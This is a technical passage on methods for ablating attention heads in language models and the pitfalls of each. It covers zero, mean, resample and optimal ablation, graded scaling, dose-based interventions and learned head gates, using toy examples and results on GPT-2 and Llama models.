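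The natural controls for a single head are the other heads in its layer, each kept alone in turn. A layer of 12 heads supplies only 11 controls, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/12 even if the head was chosen on separate data, and the evidence has to come from the size of its lead. Suppose the average margin is 3 in the intact model, −4 with all 12 heads removed, −1 with the chosen head alone, and between −4.2 and −3.5 with any other head alone. If no damaged run gets an answer right, accuracy is zero for all 12 heads. The margin still shows that the chosen head recovers three of the seven units lost, while no other head recovers more than half a unit. The log-probabilities of the two answers would then show whether the chosen head made the right answer more likely or only made the wrong one less likely.

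## Replacing a head's output with typical values

In the invented four-head layer, zero ablation hid the signals of h1, h2 and h3 because it removed the offsets that normally cancel one another. Researchers have proposed several replacements for zero that are closer to what a head normally adds. Each preserves something of the removed head, which changes what the test measures.

### The average and the variation

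An appendix to *Thinking Sparks!* splits the output of head h at position t on text x into two parts:

a_h,t(x) = μ_h,t + δ_h,t(x)

Here μ is the head's average output at that position over a reference dataset, and δ is the difference between that average and the output on this text. Mean ablation keeps only μ, while zero ablation keeps neither.

If the two answers are equally common, the average outputs in the four-head layer are the offsets 3, −2, −1 and 0. Keeping h1 and setting the others to their averages gives s = (3 + y) − 2 − 1 + 0 = y, which is always right. Keeping h2 or h3 gives 0.5y, which is also always right. Keeping h4 gives 0, so the model still gives no answer. Accuracy now separates the three heads that carry a signal from the one that doesn't, but it cannot show that h1's signal is twice as strong as h2's.

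Mean ablation also repairs the ranking in the version with normalisation. The table shows the average margin with each head kept alone.

| Head kept | Others at zero | Others at their averages |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| h2 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| h3 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| h4 | 0 | 0 |

The averages of the other heads cancel h1's offset, so h1 comes out ahead.

These results depend on the reference data. If +1 were the right answer in 70% of the reference texts, the averages would be 3.4, −1.8, −0.8 and 0. Keeping h2 would then give s = 0.6 + 0.5y, which is positive for both answers. On test data with the same 70% share, h2 and the empty head h4 would both score 70%. Nur'aini and colleagues guarded against this by computing each head's average from equal numbers of positive, negative and neutral texts.

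Averages can leak information in less obvious ways. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson computed a separate average for each position in the prompt. If only the longest prompt reaches the last few positions, the "average" there is just that prompt's own output. They avoided this by pooling the late positions.

The result also depends on whether the average comes from task prompts or general text. An average over indirect-object prompts retains whatever those prompts have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. An average over ordinary web pages, like those in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), mostly lacks this shared information. A head that signals only that a name comes next would therefore look useful only with the web average.

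### Output from another text

Resample ablation inserts a vector that the head produced on a different text, rather than an average. The vector therefore has a normal size and direction, but it carries information about the wrong text.

Suppose a researcher keeps h1 and takes the other three outputs from a text whose right answer is y′. Then s = y + y′, so the model is right when the two answers agree and gives no answer when they differ. With h2 kept, s = 0.5y + 1.5y′, so the model always gives the other text's answer and is right half the time. The same happens with h4 kept, so accuracy no longer distinguishes h2 from h4. The average margin still does, since it is 0.5 for h2 and 0 for h4.

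Li and Janson call this effect spoofing and contrast it with deletion, the loss of information the model needs. In their example, a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that information, it should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, which measures the information the component provided. If it instead receives the component's output from the other input, it assigns all its probability to the wrong label, and the resulting infinite loss no longer measures that information.

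A replacement can also spoof by contradicting the rest of the network. Li and Janson, like Grant and colleagues, do not treat leaving the natural distribution as a fault in itself, because the parts of a network determine one another so closely that almost any intervention leaves it. Staying inside the distribution does not prevent spoofing, since an output from another text can mislead the model even when every activation looks normal.

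The damage from resampling depends heavily on how similar the texts are. Resampling does relatively little harm on one of Li and Janson's tasks, where all the prompts follow a single template (for example, "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18"). It does much more harm on the indirect-object task, because those prompts have several sentence structures and a head's output at one position may be replaced by its output at an unrelated word.

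Counterfactual ablation reduces the problem by taking the replacement output from a second prompt that matches the original word for word except for the names. Such pairs are hard to make for free text, where adding "not" shifts every later word by one position. The replacement also carries information about everything the two prompts share, so the removal is incomplete.

### The constant that does the least damage

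Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, fixes a component at whatever constant disturbs the model least:

a* = argmin_a E[ L(M_A(X, a), M(X)) ]

M(X) is the intact model's prediction on text X, M_A(X, a) is its prediction with component A held at a, and L measures how far the two predictions diverge. The search for a* uses gradient descent, starting from the component's average.

No replacement that ignores the text can give a lower average loss than the best constant. Zero and the mean are both constants, and resampling from an independently chosen text amounts to drawing a constant at random. The mean is the best constant if the prediction depends linearly on the component's output and the loss is squared error. Real models are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor replacement.

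Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect-object task by removing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in turn.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.058 | 11% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.056 | 18% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.041 | 33% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.030 | 89% | 1 |
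| Optimal | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, mean ablation does three times as much damage as replacing the output with the best constant, and zero ablation does nine times as much. Li and Janson attribute all of the extra damage to spoofing, because the best constant gives the model no more information about the text than zero does.

That argument is sound for information about the text, but a fitted constant could switch on a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, since dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup name movers make that less reassuring, because they come from the same model and task. Liu and Chen's experiments showed that trained interventions tend to find hidden pathways. A constant has much less freedom than the interventions they tested, so the risk is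 probably smaller, but a low loss under optimal ablation does not rule it out.

The same study includes an experiment closer to a keep-one test. For each replacement method, Li and Janson searched for the best circuit that kept 1,000 of the 32,491 connections between GPT-2 small's components, replacing what passed along the others. The best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. A test's result can depend more on the replacement values when the test removes more of the model.

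The choice of ablation method also affects how good a given circuit appears. Under the three older methods, the search found circuits that were smaller than the one Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand and had 84 to 85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better than the handmade one.

Using optimal ablation in a keep-one test on GPT-2 small requires fitting constants for 143 heads at once. At 64 numbers per head, that is 9,152 numbers, so the fitting needs its own data. The run with every head removed also needs constants fitted in the same way. Without both precautions, some of the remaining head's score may come from the constants.

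That control could be very strong in late layers. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson replaced the attention output at the last position with fitted constants in every layer after a chosen one. When the replacement began around layer 35, the predictions diverged from the intact model's by less than 0.01. Almost any single head kept in one of those layers, with the others replaced this way at the last position, would appear to preserve the model's performance.

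### Heads that are often silent

The average output is a bad substitute for a head that usually adds nothing. Suppose a head adds a vector of length 10 on one text in ten and nothing on the other nine. Its average output has length 1, which the head never produces on any text. On the nine texts, replacing the output with zero would be exactly right, while mean ablation adds a vector of length 1.

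Peak ablation sets each number in the head's output to its most common value, which for this head is zero. The most common value can also mislead. If +1 is the right answer in 70% of texts, the most common output of h1 is 4, and inserting 4 signals +1 to the later layers for every text.

Many real heads add very little on a given text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* tested 14 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The experiment zeroed the heads that met a given criterion for inactivity on each question. On average, about 12% of heads could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The share ranged from about 6% in one Qwen model to 21% in one OLMo model. The most reliable criterion was whether a head's output vector was short compared with those of the other heads in its layer.

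For these heads, zero is close to the normal output, so zero ablation barely disturbs the stream. This doesn't show that zero ablation works for heads in general, because the criterion selected heads whose outputs were already small. A head can also meet the criterion on one text but not another. The study mentions earlier work on a head in Llama 2 7B that was dormant on Wikipedia articles. Zeroing it there didn't change the loss, but its effect could differ on code from GitHub.

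A common sign that a head is inactive is that it puts most of its attention on the first token. Attention weights must sum to 1, so even an inactive head has to attend to something, and attending to the first token often adds little because that token's value vector is close to zero. This suggests switching a head off by sending all its attention to the first token and leaving the rest of its computation unchanged. In a left-to-right model, the first position can attend only to itself, so if every text begins with the same marker, the head then adds the same vector on every text. For a head that normally attends to the first token when inactive, that vector is its usual inactive output. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) likewise edits a head's attention weights instead of its output, in the image model CLIP.

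However, inactive heads direct their attention to different tokens in different models. They use the first token in Llama 3.1 8B, usually the second in Qwen2.5-7B, and two tokens in OLMo-2 7B. When the inactive-heads study selected heads by their attention to the first token, it could zero fewer than 5% of them on average within the same accuracy limit.

Attending to the first token also doesn't prove that a head adds nothing. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a head in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B that attends overwhelmingly to the first token, the start marker. Zeroing the head's output lowered accuracy on programming tasks by 47 percentage points. Redirecting its attention to the marker would presumably change its output little, so the two methods could give opposite impressions of the head's importance.

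### Keeping the original attention patterns

Pattern-preserving ablation, the two-run method from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, sets the removed head's output to zero but holds the attention patterns fixed. In a keep-one test, the surviving head's attention pattern would therefore still reflect the influence of the missing heads. An induction head would still attend to "Stanley", even without the earlier head that made the match possible, so the test would show whether it can copy the word but not whether it can find it. The offset problem would also remain unless the researcher replaced the zeros with typical values.

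*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that pattern-preserving and full ablation gave similar results. Those experiments removed one head at a time, which leaves most attention patterns nearly intact even under full ablation. Removing almost all the heads can change the patterns much more.

### When the substitute makes little difference

Bair and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation by removing five of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads, chosen for their effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the standard deviation over four runs.

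| Replacement | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Mean | −36.3 ± 5.9 | −55.4 ± 9.4 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

The differences between the methods are smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the damage must therefore come from losing the part of the heads' output that varies with the text, rather than a constant offset. Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by only 6 points, so general disruption does not explain the damage either. Bair and colleagues had picked the heads using zero ablation, which may account for some of that method's small lead.

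In preliminary experiments, they also kept the mathematics heads and knocked out most of the others. The model did poorly, and they concluded that the mathematics heads are necessary but not sufficient. That may well be true, since five heads can hardly do everything a word problem requires. But although zero and mean ablation agreed when applied to five heads, that doesn't tell us how much of this failure came from setting most of the network to zero.

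Mean ablation can also blur differences between heads. In a pilot experiment for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean-ablating five "reasoning" heads lowered a small model's score on a mathematics competition from about 60 to about 50. Mean-ablating five heads from the original model's circuit had the same effect. The researchers took this as a reason to use zero ablation, partly because their prompts varied too much in length and content to give a meaningful average. That objection to the average is fair, but finding a difference doesn't make a method better, because the two groups may really have mattered about equally.

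### Replacing all heads but one

Most of these comparisons replace few heads. Bair and colleagues' table covers 0.5% of the model's heads, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* mean-ablates between 1% and 20%. A keep-one test on a layer of 16 heads replaces 94% of that layer's heads, and small errors tolerable for a few heads can add up.

The first difficulty is that averaging each head's output separately ignores how the heads vary together. In Anthropic's two-head model, one head predicts 4 after every 1, and the other cancels that prediction unless a 0 appeared earlier. If half the texts contain a 0, the cancelling head's average output removes half the prediction. If we keep the predicting head and replace the other's output with its average, the model predicts 4 at half strength in every text, whereas the intact model predicts it at full strength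 or not at all.

Replacing outputs with their averages also shrinks the stream. Suppose the varying parts of 16 heads are uncorrelated and each has a typical length of 1. Their sum then has a typical length of √16 = 4. Replacing 15 heads with their averages leaves a varying part of length 1, and layer normalisation may then enlarge everything else in the stream. Resampling keeps the length at 4, but 15/16 of the variance now comes from other texts. Optimal ablation fits all the constants together, so it can find values that work well together, but it cannot restore variation that depended on the text.

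If every other head in the model is removed, mean ablation cannot restore the surviving head's normal input either. Every earlier head outputs its average, so no information about the current text has moved between positions.

The earlier tests that kept sets of heads gave mixed results under mean ablation. The circuits from Wang et al. and Nur'aini et al. did well, while the top-ranked heads from Stöhr et al. mostly failed. None of these experiments kept only one head.

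*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes mean ablation as only a partial answer to unfamiliar activations. Ahmad and colleagues go further and treat every replacement, typical or not, as a disturbance of uncontrolled size. For a keep-one test, it is practical to repeat the run with at least two substitutes, each time using the same substitute in the control that removes every head. If a head outperforms that control with zeros, averages and resampled outputs alike, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them. If it does so only with averages, a missing offset is a likely reason it failed with zeros, and the head may still carry the answer.

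## Scaling a head's contribution by degrees

All the tests so far alter the intact model in a single step. Graded scaling makes the same change in small steps. Scaling a head to 90% of its usual strength keeps the residual stream close to what later layers received in training, so the effect of that first step is evidence about the intact model. The later steps show where the behaviour starts to break down.

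The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a head and a set of prompts, each with a right answer and a competing answer.
2. Multiply the head's output by a number α at every position, before the output joins the residual stream. In the earlier notation, this sets the mask ξ_h to α.
3. Run the prompts at several values, for example α = 1, 0.9, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and record the average margin each time.
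4. Estimate the slope near the intact model by dividing the fall in margin between α = 1 and α = 0.9 by 0.1.
5. Compare this slope with the total fall between α = 1 and α = 0. On a straight line the two are equal, so a difference means that the curve bends.

If a model only added up its heads' outputs, every curve would be a straight line. The curves bend because of layer normalisation, threshold units and later heads that shift their attention. Gong and colleagues note that, for the same reason, scaling a component down steadily need not change the output scores steadily.

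A researcher can gradually scale one head down to zero while leaving the others intact, which ends at the leave-one-out test. Keeping that head intact and scaling down all the others instead ends at the keep-one test.

### Both versions in the four-head layer

In the invented four-head layer, keeping h1 at full strength and multiplying the other three heads by α gives

s = (3 + y) + α(−3 + y) = 3(1 − α) + (1 + α)y

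When the right answer is +1, s is always positive. When it is −1, s equals 2 − 4α, which is negative only if α is above 0.5. Accuracy therefore jumps from 50% to 100% as α rises past 0.5, although h1 itself does not change. The average of y·s is 1 + α, so it falls linearly from 2 in the intact model (α = 1) to h1's own signal of 1 at α = 0.

The table gives the same results for every head, along with the average margin when only the named head is scaled.

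| Head | Others scaled: accuracy is 100% if | Others scaled: average margin | Head itself scaled: average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | α > 0.5 | 1 + α | 1 + α |
| h2 | α > 0.43 | 0.5 + 1.5α | 1.5 + 0.5α |
| h3 | α > 0.2 | 0.5 + 1.5α | 1.5 + 0.5α |
| h4 | α > 0 | 2α | 2 |

Accuracy makes the empty head h4 look like the best one to keep. As the other heads are scaled down, the model stays right until they reach zero, because h4 has no offset to upset the sum. The average margin does not mislead in this way. Scaling each head in turn changes the margin with slopes of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the four heads' signals.

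One person's informal notes describe a similar sharp drop in accuracy in a small model that finds the largest of five digits. The model was 100% accurate with 8% of a head's attention score for the largest digit left in place, and 64% accurate with none. However, this experiment scaled attention scores, not head outputs.

### What the small steps gain

Scaling adds little without normalisation, because the average margin already ranked the heads correctly under complete removal. Complete removal did distort the comparison when the output was normalised to s/√(9 + s²), and the slope at α = 1 corrects the distortion.

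| Head | Signal | Slope at α = 1 | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| h2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| h3 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| h4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slopes are proportional to the signals, while the losses make h2 look much more important than h3. A tiny change leaves s near 2 or −2, where the output curve is equally steep, so the effects of an offset on the two answers cancel. Removing a head completely moves s to points where the steepness differs. The step has to be small, because the slope for h1 measured between α = 1 and α = 0.9 is 0.24 instead of 0.19.

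Scaling can also reveal a hidden pathway. Suppose the version without normalisation has the added threshold unit r = max(0, s − 3) and the output s − 5r. With h1 intact and the others scaled down, r stays at zero until α falls below 0.5. The average margin is 1 + α above that point and 6α − 1.5 below it, so the slope changes from 1 to 6. A keep-one test measures only the margin at α = 0, which averages −1.5, so h1 would seem harmful. Extending the line from above α = 0.5 to α = 0 gives 1, the head's true signal.

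In a real model, a bend in the curve shows where something changes but doesn't identify what changes. Suppose a researcher keeps an induction head and scales down the earlier head that supplies its keys. The match score falls gradually, but because of the softmax, attention can shift sharply to other words. The resulting bend comes from the induction head's dependence on the earlier head, which also exists in the intact model, and not from unfamiliar activations.

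### The slope as an importance score

The exact slope at α = 1 doesn't require any scaled runs. Backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in training, gives the slopes for all heads at once. Michel and colleagues used this to decide which heads to prune. With L(x) for the model's loss on text x, their score is

I_h = average over x of |∂L(x)/∂ξ_h|, at ξ_h = 1

By the chain rule, the derivative equals the dot product of the head's output with the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, so computing it takes only one forward and one backward pass over the data. The score is also a first-order estimate of the damage from removing the head, calculated as if the loss kept changing at its initial rate from ξ_h = 1 to ξ_h = 0. To compare heads from different layers, Michel and colleagues divided each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer.

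They took the absolute value on each text before averaging, and found this crucial because large positive and negative effects would otherwise cancel. In the four-head layer, this makes the score measure the size of a head's offset instead of its signal. If the loss is the negative margin, the slopes for h1 on the two kinds of text are −4 and 2. Their plain average is −1, which reflects the signal, while the average of their absolute values is 3, the size of the offset. The scores for the four heads are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which match their offsets in size.

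The score still works for pruning, since it correctly identifies h3 and h4 as the heads that can be removed without harm. In BERT and the translator, pruning by this score also worked better than pruning by the damage from removing each head separately. But a researcher who wants to know how much a head contributes to the right answer should average the signed slopes, because a high score under the absolute version may mean only that the model relies on the head's constant output.

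### Moving towards another input's value

Scaling towards zero shrinks a head's offset and its signal together. Ahmad and colleagues, in a study from October 2026, vary the signal alone. They used pairs of statements that differ in one detail, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome" (an invented example), which a model had to label true or false. A component has the activation a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner. Let m be the average of the two and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Holding the component at a value v then amounts to a dose of

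λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 gives the component its own value, 0 gives it the midpoint between its value and its partner's, and −1 gives it the partner's value. A dose below −1 exaggerates the partner's value.

Head h1 from the invented layer outputs 4 when the right answer is +1 and 2 when it is −1, so m is 3. Different interventions on h1 give these doses:

| Intervention on h1 | Dose when y = +1 | Dose when y = −1 |
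|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Halve the output | −1 | +2 |
| Zero | −3 | +3 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Resample, same answer | +1 | +1 |
| Resample, other answer | −1 | −1 |

Halving the output when the right answer is +1 gives 2, exactly what h1 outputs when the right answer is −1. A scaled-down head can therefore send a misleading signal instead of a weaker one. The two scales are related by

λ = α + (1 − α) · 2m/Δ

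They agree only when the head has no offset (m = 0). If a researcher moves h1 along the dose axis instead, its output is 3 + λy and the sum is (1 + λ)y. The offset stays at 3, and the model is right at every dose above −1.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that researchers who use zero, mean or resample ablation apply a dose they haven't chosen. Zero ablation gives a dose of 2m/Δ, which is neutral only if the midpoint m is zero. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference texts are balanced, but not for every pair. When a component barely distinguishes the two statements, Δ is small and the dose can be large. The largest dose in their data had a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of task prompts is like tossing a coin to choose a dose of +1 or −1.

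The dose scale applies in fewer cases than α. It requires a matched partner for every prompt, and it is undefined for a head such as h4, whose output never differs between partners. A real head's output is also a vector, and zero or the mean usually lies off the straight line between the two partners' outputs, so a single number describes only part of the change.

### The straight-line law

The main experiment used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found a "core" of one or two feed-forward neurons. Moving the core to its partner's value cut the combined margin on true and false statements by 53 to 57%.

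They then held the core at different doses and measured the contribution of later components. For a component r, the contribution E_r is the fall in margin when r takes the value it would have on the partner statement, with the core held at the corresponding dose there. A negative contribution means that r opposes the right answer. Their proposed law is

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

Here own_r is a constant and γ_r is the coupling between r and the core. A component with a positive γ_r, called a relay, passes on the core's signal. A component with a negative γ_r, called a counterweight, opposes the core, but less strongly as the core's signal weakens.

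Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, mostly single neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. A nonzero slope shows that a component responds to the core, but not that it responds in a straight line. To test that, they fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The predictions had an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model (1 would be perfect), and a median error of about 9% of a component's range.

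Because the new doses lie between the fitted ones, many other smooth curves would have passed the test too, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. The law also needed separate constants for true and false statements. Without them, its predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing the average. The test is more convincing as evidence against the idea that a backup stays inactive until the core's signal falls below some level and then switches on, because such a backup would show a flat stretch followed by a rise.

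The straight line does not fit outside the natural range, from +1 to −1. The table shows the values for one counterweight in Gemma on true statements, compared with a line through the first two.

| Dose on the core | Measured contribution | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1.42 | −1.42 |
| −1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| −3 | 1.06 | 2.37 |
| −5 | 1.18 | 4.26 |
| −7 | 1.22 | 6.16 |

The neuron pushes the intact model away from the right answer. Once the core carries the opposite signal, the neuron pushes the model toward the right answer, but its response then levels off. An ablation that produces a dose of −5 is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the neuron responds in normal use.

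### The same test on the name movers

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues treated two of the three name movers as the core. They moved the outputs of these two heads towards the outputs the heads give when the two names in the prompt are swapped. Ten heads of the known circuit are in later layers, so they can respond to this change. Seven of the ten followed the law, all as counterweights: five backups, the third name mover and one negative name mover.

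The negative name mover had the steepest slope, at −0.89. The steepest backup had a slope of −0.13, and the five backups' slopes add up to −0.31. In this experiment, more of the response came from a head that stopped suppressing the answer than from the backups taking over the job.

Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The third was also a negative name mover, and its contribution first fell and then rose. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it received the core's signal mainly through the first negative name mover. When they scaled the first negative name mover together with the core, the third head's curve became nearly straight and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27. A bend in one head's curve can thus come from another head that lies between it and the head being scaled.

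The count of seven depends on some choices. A head passed if the curved part of its fit was no larger than the linear part, so a curve could pass even if it reversed direction inside the natural range. The actual fits were much better than that, with a median R² of 0.97. But when the intact model's data point was left out, two of the later heads no longer passed, and one earlier head, which the core cannot affect, passed. With a different choice of reference values, all ten later heads passed.

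Ahmad and colleagues argue from these results that self-repair is a standing coupling, in which the backups and suppressing heads already react to the core in the intact model and removing the core only makes the reaction visible. Layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, whereas Rushing and Nanda found roughly 30% when they removed heads. The two figures are compatible because replacing a value with its partner's doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

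The argument is strong for the components that followed the law, because they were already responding at doses within the natural range. It doesn't cover all self-repair. A component that had no coupling in the intact model and became active only after a removal would be a genuine switching backup, and Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out such components.

### Scaling the name movers towards zero

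In a more ordinary scaling experiment on the same task, Gong and colleagues multiplied the outputs of all three name movers by the same factor and measured how the eight backups responded. In the table, α is the fraction of the name movers' output that remains. The third column compares the size of the backups' outputs with their size in the intact model, and the last column shows how much further the margin falls when a backup is removed.

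| α | Margin | Backups' output size | Further loss without a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.583 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 0.75 | 2.502 | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 2.441 | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 0.25 | 2.398 | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 0 | 2.357 | 1.150 | 0.104 |

(These figures come from a different run from the fall of 2.57 to 2.29 given earlier.)

The backups' outputs grew by almost the same amount at every step, 15% in all, while those of randomly chosen heads grew by less than 1%. This agrees with the standing-coupling account, even though the name movers' outputs moved towards zero rather than towards their values on another prompt. The evidence is weaker than a separate curve for each head would be, because eight heads that each switched on at a different level could also produce a smooth average.

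The margin falls by 0.081 in the first quarter of the removal and by 0.041 in the last, so the initial slope of about 0.32 overstates the total loss of 0.23. Both figures are far below the name movers' direct contribution to the margin, which was 2.52 in the main experiment. Reducing that contribution by a quarter would by itself lower the margin by about 0.63, but the margin fell by only 0.08. Other components therefore compensated for nearly nine tenths of the reduction at the first step, about the same share as after complete removal.

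Small steps reduce the problem of unfamiliar activations but not the problem of self-repair. The slope at α = 1 measures the head's contribution together with all of the later components' responses to it. To separate the two, a researcher has to freeze the later components or measure the head's direct effect.

### Flat curves

A flat curve doesn't prove that a component does nothing. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) studied image generators in which a few tokens, called sinks, receive far more attention than the rest. They scaled down the attention to these tokens in steps and, in separate runs, altered the tokens' value vectors. Both interventions differ from scaling a head's output because the head can still gather information from the other tokens.

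The curves were flat all the way to complete removal. At every step, the confidence interval for the change in how well the image matched its text prompt included zero. The intermediate steps rule out a harmful effect that appears at partial strength and disappears at complete removal.

The images did change. On LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where 0 is identical, removing the top sink from one layer gave a distance of 0.19, and removing the top five gave 0.31. In a more aggressive version of the test, masking the top sink changed the image about six times as much as masking a random token. Wu and Summa conclude that the sinks aren't needed for matching the prompt, which is narrower than saying they have no effect. Similarly, a flat margin curve for a head shows only that the margin doesn't depend on that head under the test's conditions.

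### What the slopes miss

A head can also have a flat curve because it is a dormant backup. In a simplified example from Gong and colleagues, the answer's score is q + (1 − q)·b, where q is the strength of the main heads and b is the backup's output. When the main heads are at full strength (q = 1), changing b doesn't affect the score, so the backup's entire curve is flat.

The remedy is to scale the main heads as well. The backup's slope is 1 − q, so it is 0.25 at q = 0.75 and rises to 1 as the main heads are scaled to zero. Gong and colleagues tested complete removal of the main heads, called name movers, in GPT-2 small. Their score has the same form as Michel and colleagues' but uses the margin instead of the loss. It separated the backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.650 in the intact model and 0.767 after removal of the name movers. The change in score between the two states gave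 an AUC of 0.911. Slopes can therefore find most of the backups, but only if the researcher already knows which main heads to weaken.

Few studies rescale heads in small steps. Researchers who rescale heads often want to steer a model, so they choose large factors. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, in *Head Pursuit*, multiplied selected heads by −1 to suppress a topic and by 5 to promote it. When they reversed 16 heads, an image-captioning model almost stopped mentioning colours, while its captions stayed reasonably accurate. The experiment shows that the heads can control the topic. But a factor of −1 changes a head's output twice as much as removing the head does, and a factor of 5 changes it four times as much, so neither factor measures the effect of small changes to the head's normal output. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, zeroed heads in a small model and warned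 that this gives later layers unfamiliar input. Sahasrabudhe suggests that rescaling would give more faithful estimates, but leaves it to future work.

If we scale the main heads and the backup in the simplified example together to strength α, the score is 1 − (1 − α)². The curve's slope is zero at α = 1, but the score falls to 0 when α does. The curve shows that the group matters and that its members depend on one another. It gives no basis for dividing the loss between them, because removing either the main heads or the backup alone doesn't change the score.

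Ahmad and colleagues found a milder form of this in the models with two core neurons. At low doses, moving both neurons changed the later components by more than the sum of the separate changes, because each neuron still carries part of the signal when only the other one moves. The same applies to a gradual keep-one test in a layer of 16 heads. The curve shows the combined effect of weakening 15 heads, so a bend in it could come from any combination of them. Tracing the bend to particular heads requires more runs that scale some of the 15 and leave the rest intact, and there are 32,768 ways to choose which heads to scale.

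## Learned gates and averages over many sets of heads

A head can have a different effect in each of those 32,768 settings, and a removal test measures it in only one. Some researchers therefore use an optimiser to search for a setting in which the model does its task well, then check which heads are on in that setting. Others measure a head's effect alongside many sets of other heads and average the results.

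When two heads are redundant, testing each one only with the other on, or only with the other off, can mislead. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly with head A, head B or both, and 50% with neither. The leave-one-out test gives each head 0 points, because the other head keeps accuracy at 90%. The keep-one test gives each head 40 points, or 80 in total, although the two together raise accuracy by only 40 points.

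### Fitting a gate for every head

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies every head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, just before the output projection. The gates work like the mask in graded scaling, but an optimiser sets them all at once instead of a researcher setting one by hand. The model's weights stay frozen, unlike in methods that train gates and weights together. Because there is only one number to learn per head, fitting the gates takes minutes even for a model with billions of parameters. The optimiser adjusts them to improve the model's next-token predictions on the correct answers in a dataset.

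After such a fit, a gate near 1 is ambiguous. The head may help, or it may make no difference, in which case nothing moves its gate away from where it started. Nam and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss:

L(G) = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ · Σ_h ln(G_h / (1 − G_h))

Here x is a prompt, y is the right continuation and G_h is the gate of head h. A positive λ rewards open gates, which keep heads, and a negative λ rewards closed gates, which remove them. A cap on the second term keeps prediction the main concern. The gates are first fitted with λ = 0. Fitting then continues from that point twice, once with a positive λ to give the gates G⁺ and once with a negative λ to give G⁻.

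| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ · (1 − G⁻) |

A head with gates of 0.98 and 0.03, for example, has an irrelevance score of 0.95.

In the invented four-head layer, this method would classify every head correctly. The offsets cancel and the signal is strongest when h1, h2 and h3 are fully on, so a weak push in either direction leaves their gates near 1 and moves only the gate of the empty head, h4.

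The redundant pair is harder to classify. The fit that favours removal can close one of the two gates without hurting performance, but the remaining head then becomes essential. One head is therefore labelled facilitating and the other irrelevant, and a different random starting point could reverse the labels.

### Roles that change from run to run

Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three datasets covering syntax, common sense and mathematics. On syntax, 63.0% of heads had an irrelevance score of at least 0.5, and 25.6% had a facilitation score of at least 0.5. The figures for common sense were similar. The models used more of their heads for mathematics, with 52.6% facilitating and 39.0% irrelevant.

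They ran every fit with ten random seeds. The table gives the percentage of heads that scored at least 0.5 in all ten runs and the percentage that did so in at least one, each as a range over the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in all runs | Facilitating in any run | Interfering in all runs | Interfering in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5 | 67.9–72.8 | 0–0.2 | 51.3–59.2 |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7 | 56.6–75.4 | 0–0.6 | 22.2–55.7 |
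| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3 | 74.4–81.1 | 0.1–1.3 | 13.8–47.2 |

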